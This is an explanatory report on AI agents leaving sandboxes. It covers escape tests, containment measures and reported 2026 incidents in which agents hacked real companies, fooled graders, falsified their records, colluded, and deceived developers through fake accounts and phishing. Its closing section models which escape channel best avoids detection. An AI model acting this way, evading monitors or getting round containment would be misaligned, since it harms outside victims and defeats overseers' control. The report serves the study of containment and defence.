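Nobody was monitoring the sandboxes for intrusions, so the escapes may not have been stealthy. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, and Marchand and colleagues note that such a crash would attract attention in real use. The tasks also use only known weaknesses, which a developer can remove by configuring the sandbox carefully and installing updates promptly. But if a developer leaves one in place, it's no longer safe to assume that a leading model couldn't exploit it.

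### Ordinary work in a leaky sandbox

Anthropic's Siren tests whether models are inclined to leave a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with a credential, a file or a simulated internet service outside that would help them finish. All 26 sandboxes are inside a stronger one that protects real systems. The instructions never permit the model to leave, but some mention a deadline or the consequences of failure. Combining these elements produces more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test.

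Siren measures three things a model might do. Suppose an agent has to repair a backup program but lacks the storage server's password, and a badly configured folder outside the sandbox contains an administrator's key. Opening the folder, or trying to, counts as reaching outside. Logging in with the key counts as using what it found. Anthropic also counts the login as "misaligned use" if no reasonable reading of the task allowed the agent to use the key.

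*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested six Claude models without the safeguards in its released products. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. So when the four newest models reached outside, they misused what they found in at most about one case in 13.

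A separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios showed a similar improvement. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 3% to 5%. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models do better, but its researchers think training examples about respecting boundaries probably helped, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, 杨's (2026) report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

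The low misuse rates are better evidence about the models' intentions than about containment. An agent that opens a folder of customer records outside its sandbox has already seen data it should not have, even if it does not use them. For a developer mainly worried about leaked data, the escape rates of 21% to 32% are more relevant. They do not estimate how often agents leave real sandboxes, though, because every sandbox in Siren had a hole and every scenario had bait. The headline of Cross (2026), *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, gives the top of the range, which readers could easily mistake for such an estimate.

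### Rules, reports and checks

Anthropic also tried three ways of keeping models inside.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Describing the sandbox and its rules | Models reached outside 68% to 96% less often |
| A tool for reporting weaknesses | Reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Checking actions before they run | Blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned use in replays |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios; misaligned use was 0.1% for Mythos 5 and zero for the others |

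The description named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". With these rules, the four newer models reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, a drop of about 90% or more from at least 21%. The 68% reduction must therefore come from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, which means the rules had the least effect on one of the two models with the worst record of misuse.

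Changes to the tasks' wording suggest why rules helped so much. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by at most six percentage points. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers deleted passages that gave the agent wide control of its computer or asked for an exhaustive search and an account of it. The models seem to have treated such passages as permission to look further, as a new employee might treat "do whatever it takes". If so, part of the problem is human error in writing the instructions, which clearer instructions would fix.

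The reporting tool gave models an alternative to exploiting a weakness or giving up on the task. The pre-run check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, automatically reviews whether an action fits what the user asked for. The 96% to 100% that Cross gives for it is probably optimistic, because it comes from replaying recorded actions, which can't show whether a blocked model would have found another way to do the same thing. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so the check may work less well in situations unlike Siren's. The figure also doesn't show how often the check blocks legitimate work.

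The zeros in the last row also don't rule out rare misuse. If a model misuses nothing in 1,700 independent trials, its true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 0.18%, or one in 570, at the 95% confidence level. Real intrusions were so rare in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that, at the same rate, 1,700 trials would probably produce none. This is a good reason to make the scenarios tempting, which can bring out behaviour that is otherwise too rare to observe.

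Even if each agent is unlikely to reach outside its sandbox, one can become likely to do so over many runs if a hole stays open. Suppose a developer runs many agents in identical leaky sandboxes, on tasks as tempting as Siren's. If each has a 25% chance of reaching outside, the chance that at least one does so within ten runs is 94%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 18% within ten runs and 87% within 100. Rules that lower the rate can therefore give the developer more time to find the hole, but someone still has to look for it.

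Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any sandbox. Siren can't support this because it has no secure sandboxes for comparison. 杨 reports Anthropic's position that the measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and patching its flaws.

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes a newer measure that uses bait like Siren's as an alarm. It involves planting decoy credentials and combining them with software hooks that can stop the model. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so an agent that tries one has gone beyond its task. Decoys may be less useful against the agents that Siren most often caught, which looked outside but used nothing, unless reading a decoy also raises the alarm.

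### When the rules drop out of view

Siren covers only Anthropic's models. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested five models from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers ran 1,800 simulated jobs in 16 kinds of work, such as sorting email, moving data and releasing software. Every job could be finished in a permitted way. They counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed something, so an agent that considered a forbidden action, or tried one that the system blocked, did not count.

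A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long jobs the software around it periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The summary may preserve the agent's progress but leave out what it must not do. In experiments where the summary omitted the prohibitions and a forbidden action was available, agents broke the rules in 55% of runs across six kinds of work and in 62% across ten others. When the researchers repeated those ten with the rules restored, agents broke none in 250 runs.

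In a further comparison across four kinds of work, agents committed violations in 87% of runs when the summary left out the rules and in none when it kept them, so shortening the record was not itself the problem. Violations also occurred without urgency, which fits the small effect of deadlines in Siren.

These violations show how often agents will take an available shortcut when no rule they can see forbids it. They don't show a willingness to break rules, because an agent that can no longer see a rule isn't knowingly defying it. Siren's most effective single measure, a list of rules, protects a sandbox only while the agent can still see the list, so developers should keep it where the summarising software can't delete it.

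The software around a model can change its behaviour in other ways. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, agents repeatedly probed the system that was testing them. GPT-5.4 made 59 times as many attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as in another setup. A rate measured in one product may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate in another. Some agents instead deliberated so much that they failed to act. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, did this in 6.8% of runs, even though the tasks were routine. Stricter rules could make this more common, so a developer would need to count abandoned jobs as well as prevented escapes.

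### Would the models behave the same outside a test?

A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully. The blog post *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) says that Anthropic raises this as a possible reason for the newer models' caution in Siren. The post also argues that the scenarios resemble real work, where agents run into missing credentials and dead ends. If so, the bait may be less likely to reveal the test than it seems.

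Other tests show that the concern is reasonable. In Anthropic's general audits of Mythos 5.2, researchers examined the model's internal activity as well as its answers. They judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

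Suppose these percentages also apply to Siren, and that a model never misuses anything when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.1's 12.7% would then come entirely from the 65% of runs in which it suspected nothing, a rate of about 19.5% in those runs. If Mythos 5.2 behaved identically when it suspected nothing, its overall rate would be about 11%. Its actual rate was no higher than 1.6%, so on these assumptions most of the improvement in Siren has a cause other than suspicion of a test. The first assumption is the weak one, because a conspicuous hole next to a useful password might make a model suspect a test far more often than an ordinary audit scenario does, and might affect the newer model more.

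Thinking it is being tested can also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four real intrusions in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Comparisons between models can also be misleading. Anthropic, discussing another set of audits, warns that researchers often fit scenarios to the models they have at the time, so a lower rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would lead it to misbehave. If the Siren team developed its scenarios mainly on older models, the newer ones could look better than they are.

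### No one to persuade

Siren's bait consists of files, credentials and services. Its scenarios include no engineer who might hand over a password in response to a misleading request, so the results can't show whether a model would rather exploit a security hole or deceive an operator. Marchand and colleagues explicitly excluded persuading operators from their test of ability. Ying and colleagues' simulations count asking an operator to step in as a safe ending. This is sensible when the request is honest, but it leaves deceptive requests untested.

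An agent may be able to find out which people it could try to manipulate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Knowing an operator's identity would make it easier to write a message tailored to that person, though manipulating them would take much more.

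Two of the measures that worked in Siren also give people more requests to handle. An agent that stops and says it lacks a password is, in effect, asking an operator for one, and someone has to read each report of a weakness. Agents should behave this way, but if busy operators grant most such requests without checking them, an agent could get some of the access it no longer takes for itself by asking for it.

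Researchers could test this by adding a simulated engineer to Siren's scenarios. The agent could get the same credential through a hole in the sandbox or from the engineer, who would release it only for certain stated reasons. Honest requests would count as acceptable, and the researchers would record how often the agent invented a reason, how often it used the hole, and which it tried first. They would also need to vary how easy each route was, since an agent that always used the hole might be choosing the easier route rather than avoiding deception.

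## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached real systems and people

In Siren, researchers deliberately set out bait to see what the models would do with it. The 2026 incidents were unplanned. AI agents strayed from their exercises and acted on other people's computers. At least eight such cases have become public. Six happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking skills for their developers. One happened inside OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

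The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking skill in which the agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Testers had usually switched off some of the safeguards that released products have, to measure the most a model could do.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the break-in. On 8 May, during training, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the internal package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some of them had used a flaw in the service to get online.

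An internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the response when the package service crashed in July did not know that agents had built a message board there.

Staff had another chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but advised that the test could continue. Agents had obtained administrator rights over the service the day before, which responders discovered only on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed it. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents were back online the next day.

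They then used the exposed logins and further flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator access in several of the company's systems. They copied four private code repositories and some private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents on its own network, OpenAI learned that they were responsible. The files the agents had stored elsewhere included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the intrusion.

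By OpenAI's account, nobody at either company approved, installed or handed over anything because an agent asked, so the case is a technical compromise. It also involved credential abuse after a human error, because the owners of the logins had exposed them.

### Deception aimed at a grading program

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

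Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercise, but they expected the grading program to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions in its account. Either way, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the flags were obtained.

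In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent also falsified its own record by making it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the logs were complete but recorded a misleading command. In that case, an employee reading the log would have been misled too, even though the agent was trying to fool a program.

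OpenAI reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers, which leaves open the possibility that there were some. The main findings of the independent investigation also concern the automated grader. The agents had opportunities to approach people. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where a message from a colleague's account might have been very persuasive, but OpenAI describes no attempt to send one. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code. The proposal triggered an automatic process that ran their code, so they didn't need a reviewer to accept the change.

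The clearest example of pressure was one agent hurrying another. The first agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had reasoned that the task did not authorise harm to real infrastructure. The second then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, as a criminal might do to an office worker. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

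The independent investigation has limits. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the communication of the agents under investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though the investigators state that the report discloses any important removals. Their assignment excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so they did not examine why the on-call staff let the June test continue, which is the decision that matters most for judging the operators.

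### One faulty setup and six incidents

The models in Irregular's exercises needed no sophisticated escape because a misunderstanding had left the connection live, although they had been told otherwise in their instructions. Anthropic accepted that either it or Irregular could have caught this by checking before the tests began.

In the first incident Anthropic reported, the made-up company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead, and attacked it in four runs. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later Anthropic assessment, it also deleted records. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

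Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist, so it decided to publish a harmful one under that name in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and spent much of the run looking for one. At one stage it also looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner exposed credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.

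The Mythos 5 case is close to the line between the two main categories. A package with a misleading name is meant to deceive whoever installs it, and the model's intended target was an imaginary employee. But only automated scanners ran the package, so no person was tricked into acting and the case counts as technical.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the system as real. Its stopping looked reassuring in July but may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic later replayed the run from various points.

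All these break-ins relied on basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and pages that did not require a login, so the owners of the real systems had also made mistakes. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the companies, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Its first search had missed a batch of runs in which the models had internet access. In one of those runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. This discovery moved the date of the earliest known intrusion from April back to January and raised the number of runs involved from six to seven. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as serious.

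On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. OpenAI (2026) writes that its model also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then used credentials it had found there to operate the site. The case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, so the two models may have been doing the same exercise, although neither company has named the site.

Much less is known about Meta's case. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model got online through Irregular's error and exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt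 Rochester (2026) questions Meta's own safeguards and monitoring, although Irregular chose the wrong setting. That is fair in one respect, since a developer can still check whether an outside tester's sandbox is sealed.

The models at Irregular used a connection that people had left open, though Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* describes the Anthropic and Meta models as having escaped. "Escaped" suits OpenAI's July agents, which broke through a barrier.

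### What the models appeared to believe

In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure. Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of a simulation, and the company took this as a sincere mistake. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The main evidence comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about one in every 100 actions. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but explained them away once it had a plan.

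Anthropic also edited the record and let the model continue from there. Adding signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that it might be, but hardly changed what it did. When an added line stated outright that the host was live and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package as planned, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Instructions about scope quickly lost their effect. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Nobody was monitoring the attack as it happened. An operator who was could probably have halted it with one message, though a message sent a little too early might have failed.

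### Why six in 141,006 is not an escape rate

None of the six runs behind the one-in-23,500 figure in Anthropic's first review involved breaking out of a sandbox, so the figure is not an escape rate. It also has serious problems as a rate of intrusions through an open connection.

The denominator is wrong for that purpose. Anthropic selected runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, but its July report doesn't give the number with a live connection. If only 1% had one, the rate among those runs would be six in 1,410, or one in 235. A run is also weak evidence about temptation if the model could easily solve the exercise in the intended way. Dividing the later total of seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would give one in 69 million, although the models' behaviour would be the same.

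The numerator also has problems. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, with the same unlucky company name, so they are closer to one event than to four. The count also leaves out the run the first search missed and any run in which a model went online without breaking into anything.

In other tests, the rate of unsanctioned actions depended heavily on the conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a faulty setup and no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These models acted only after describing the setting as simulated, which it was, so the percentages may not carry over to real systems. In AISI's test, where every agent had internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). That figure includes milder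 acts than intrusion, such as registering accounts with outside services.

Dividing by the number of agents would be even less meaningful at OpenAI. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, largely because they had read one another's messages. One agent's discovery could therefore lead hundreds of others to take part. An isolated agent may be far less likely to do the same, and the chance may be close to zero if it lacks the skill to find the flaw itself.

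To get a usable rate, a developer would have to count the runs with a known open path, separate them by model and difficulty, and record every use of the path. None of the companies has published such a count.

### A harmful update and an invented engineer

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so its agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Their task was to break into three simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems.

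AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for others to use. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

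One agent took most of the 17 actions in a single sustained effort. While searching the internet for anything connected to its task, it found a developer who maintained a network-scanning program called myNetwork. The developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the sandbox's records, and the agent wrongly concluded that the program was part of the exercise. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent expected a machine inside the exercise to install the program's next version automatically. To get harmful code into that version, it needed the developer to accept a change.

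The agent hid the code in what looked like a bug fix. It also emailed two developers under false names. Some of the emails carried malware meant to capture login details, which the agent could have used to accept the change itself, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants in another of the developer's projects. The agent was trying to deceive people, steal credentials and manipulate software at the same time, and any one of these might have been enough.

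Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the proposed change by chance. He was looking for projects to contribute to after being turned down for more than 20 internships. He publicly warned that the change contained malware. The account that had proposed it denied this, altered the code to look harmless, and later claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing.

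A second account, named Lena Brandt and supposedly run by an engineer in Germany, then reported that the code was clean. The agent controlled this account too. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

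This nearly worked on Demir. He told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, and both checks supported his suspicion. The maintainer rejected the update "for security reasons".

Demir's test succeeded because he looked at what the code did instead of relying on what its author told him. Running the code carried some risk, since it briefly gave the agent control inside his isolated environment. At XZ Utils, extra accounts had also pressured a maintainer, but no outsider spoke up in time to keep Jia Tan from gaining control of releases. In this incident an outsider did speak up in time, but only because he needed something to put on his résumé. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

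The project had nothing to do with the exercise, so the agent would have gained nothing if the maintainer had agreed, but the program's real users could have installed the malware. A containment failure can therefore hurt outsiders even when it does not help the agent reach its goal.

Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker. His warning did not reach AISI, whose security staff discovered the activity separately on 28 July when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

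Staff had made mistakes before the alert. In some runs they had given the agents the instructions for an easier version of the exercise, so no permitted solution seemed to exist. But some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and AISI had no system for watching the runs live. AISI concedes that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable.

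AISI can't tell whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes to a test. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the case "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". Risky Bulletin found it less surprising, because models are trained on hacking reports that contain a great deal about social engineering. These views are compatible. Few people doubted that a model could write under a false name, and the new information is that one did so for days without being told to deceive anyone.

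### The incidents in one table

The table applies the sorting rule used for human intruders. "Open connection" means that people had left internet access on by mistake.

| Incident | Channel and code | People targeted | Human errors | How found | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Zero-day, then exposed logins and further flaws; technical | None reported | Warning signs not passed on; test allowed to continue after June alert | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI's alert of 19 July led to the cause | Credentials, private code and some private data taken |
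| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open connection; technical | None reported | Open connection; fictional target with a real company's name | Review in July | Live database entered, records deleted |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open connection, harmful package, then a leaked credential; technical | None directly | Open connection | Review in July | Package ran on 15 systems; one company's database entered |
| Anthropic, internal model | Open connection; technical | None reported | Open connection | Review in July | One company's application entered |
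| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Open connection; technical | None reported | Open connection; first review missed the run | Collecting transcripts in August | Other organisations' systems entered |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Open connection, then credentials from the site; technical | None reported | Open connection; fictional target with a real site's name | Irregular informed OpenAI | One website entered |
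| Meta at Irregular | Open connection; technical | None reported | Open connection | Unclear | One company's systems entered and reportedly changed |
| AISI | Deliberate internet access; human-targeted attempt that failed | Two developers and the student who objected | Wrong instructions; no live monitoring | Alert about unusual traffic | None found beyond brief access to the student's isolated environment |

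Seven of the eight cases are technical and one is a failed attempt on people, but this ratio is misleading because the cases are not all independent. Six of the seven technical cases involve the same testing company and, as far as is known, the same kind of mistake, much as a single flaw in a popular product can lead to hundreds of breaches. The eight cases came from three setups, at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, and one of the three led to an attack on people.

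### Mistakes at the developers, deception outside

People made mistakes in all eight cases, but as far as the published accounts show, no agent caused those mistakes. The people an agent is known to have deceived, or tried to deceive, had no role in running that agent.

Part of this pattern follows from how the tests were built. In Anthropic's runs, the model alternated between reasoning and actions with no human messages in between, so it had no engineer to ask for wider access. AISI's agents also worked on their own, but they could write to strangers over the internet, and those strangers were the only people they could deceive.

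Most of the agents also did not need an operator's help. At Irregular, the connection was already open. At OpenAI, staff let the June test continue without any persuasion. By contrast, the agent in the myNetwork case needed either the maintainer's approval or his login to get its code into the program, and it tried to get both. This is one case with one model, but it fits the simple explanation that agents turn to people when a person controls the next step.

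The human errors found in every incident explain how the agents got as far as they did, but we can't tell from them how much more often agents misbehave when operators are careless. Irregular's connection, for example, was probably also open in many runs in which nothing happened. Finding a weak check in every successful breach has the same limitation.

### What these incidents could have missed

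An attack that works by persuading an operator might go undetected. Suppose an agent gives an engineer a false reason for a new network connection and the engineer approves it. The change would be recorded as authorised, and the resulting traffic would be permitted. The 2026 cases were discovered through a network scan, a crash, strange traffic and searches of old transcripts, all of which are much more likely to reveal a break-in than a misleading conversation.

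The first stage of Anthropic's largest search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for review. That stage could have missed a transcript in which a model misled an employee without going online. The search is good evidence that few other intrusions like the four known ones occurred, but it was not designed to find cases where a model deceived staff.

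Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident, paused the run, and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they told it that its answer was a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people, though the effect was modest and was seen only in replays. Anthropic also found that the model never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

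The model's reasoning still misled others. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same argument in July. Nobody has shown that the model intended to mislead anyone, so this does not count as social engineering. But an agent's explanation can mislead an operator even when the agent isn't trying to persuade them.

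The tasks probably made deception more likely. AISI had told its agents to act as cybersecurity experts, and human experts who test a company's defences often send false emails, as CISA's red team does. An agent fixing a billing program has no comparable reason to invent an engineer in Germany. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and disabled filters had attacked real targets.

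The missing safeguards had an effect too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by more than 99% when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's coding product. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often customers' assistants will do such things, but a better one to the risk inside developers and testing companies, which routinely run models without these protections, often before anyone knows what the models can do.

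Finally, which incidents are known depends on who looked for them. A developer that has never searched its old transcripts would have no incidents to report, even if its agents had caused some. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found the January incident only because an outside organisation was about to read its transcripts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the companies took to notice.

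## Which channel a containment design makes cheapest

The incidents of 2026 are too few, and came to light too haphazardly, to show which channel is cheapest for an AI in a given sandbox, but a simple calculation can make the comparison precise. "Cheapest" here refers mainly to the agent's risk of being noticed and stopped, which would end its chance to make further attempts. Money matters little because one more attempt costs almost nothing.

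### Success before getting caught

Suppose each attempt through a channel ends in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability p. With probability q, it gets the agent caught, which ends the effort. Otherwise it fails without consequences and the agent can try again. The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is p, on the second (1 − p − q) × p, and so on. Adding these up gives the chance of success before being caught:

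p ÷ (p + q).

The effort lasts 1 ÷ (p + q) attempts on average. The same formula gave the odds of a phishing message fooling someone before anyone reports it. The values in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or q for a real sandbox.

| Channel | p | q | Chance of success | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet search for a software flaw | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |
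| Approaching a person | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% | 4 |
| Approaching a person who rarely reports | 0.05 | 0.02 | 71% | 14 |

A single approach to a person is 50 times as likely to work as a single technical attempt. The technical search is still far more likely to succeed overall, because it can continue for hundreds of attempts before anyone notices, while one in five approaches to a person is reported and ends the effort. If people reported a tenth as often, approaching them would also have a good chance of success. A channel with a very low chance of success per attempt (p) can therefore be the easiest to attack through if its chance of detection per attempt (q) is even lower.

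An alarm counts towards q only if it leads someone to stop the agent, which OpenAI's June alert did not.

The formula also assumes unlimited time. If the agent can make at most N attempts, its chance of success falls to

p ÷ (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ).

With 100 attempts, the technical search succeeds only about 9% of the time, while approaching a person still works 20% of the time. The technical search becomes more likely to succeed after about 226 attempts. The better route may therefore shift from persuasion to exploits as runs get longer. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox.

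*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) uses a similar economic model of a thief who uses one secret exploit on victim after victim until somebody discovers it. Doubling the chance of discovery per theft halves the thief's expected income. An agent that needs to escape only once is harder to deter. Doubling q for the technical search lowers the agent's chance of success only from 91% to 83%, and lowering it to 20% would require multiplying q by forty.

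### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a sandbox either has a flaw the agent can find or it doesn't. Suppose half the sandboxes have a flaw that gives each attempt a 0.002 chance of success, and the other half have none. The average p is still 0.001, but the overall chance of success drops from 91% to 48%, because every attempt fails in half the sandboxes.

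Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that the many attempts of a worm or a network of hijacked computers typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. AI could make the attempts differ from one another. Lohn finds that defenders can compensate by adding layers of defense, because the number of independent attacks needed to get through all the layers grows exponentially with the number of layers.

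Attackers who learn need far fewer attempts. If each of three layers fails against 5% of attempts, an attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about 8,000 attempts on average. If each layer stays broken once beaten, as in another of Lohn's models, the attacker needs only about 60, of which 57 fail. Detection then matters a great deal, because an attacker who fails 57 times, with a 5% chance of being detected each time, goes unnoticed only about one time in 20. Lohn calculates that with 15 such layers, each taking about 20 attempts, 100,000 separate attackers would have less than a 5% chance of even one success between them.

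That result depends on the layers being separate. If one operator can switch off several of them, those count as one layer. The result also assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves for fear that defenders are listening. OpenAI's agents shared their findings freely. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Some agents sought out others with little budget left and pressed them to take part. If defenders catch one agent in such a group, the rest keep working with everything it discovered, so q has to be the chance of stopping the whole group.

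Earlier attempts to manipulate a person can make the next one more or less likely to succeed, since a strange request puts an engineer on guard and a long run of ordinary ones makes the engineer less wary.

### Five designs

The judgements below assume a capable model that keeps trying to get past its limits. They rank channels by the model's chance of succeeding through each one before anyone stops it.

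| Design | Likely cheapest channel | Main evidence | Confidence |
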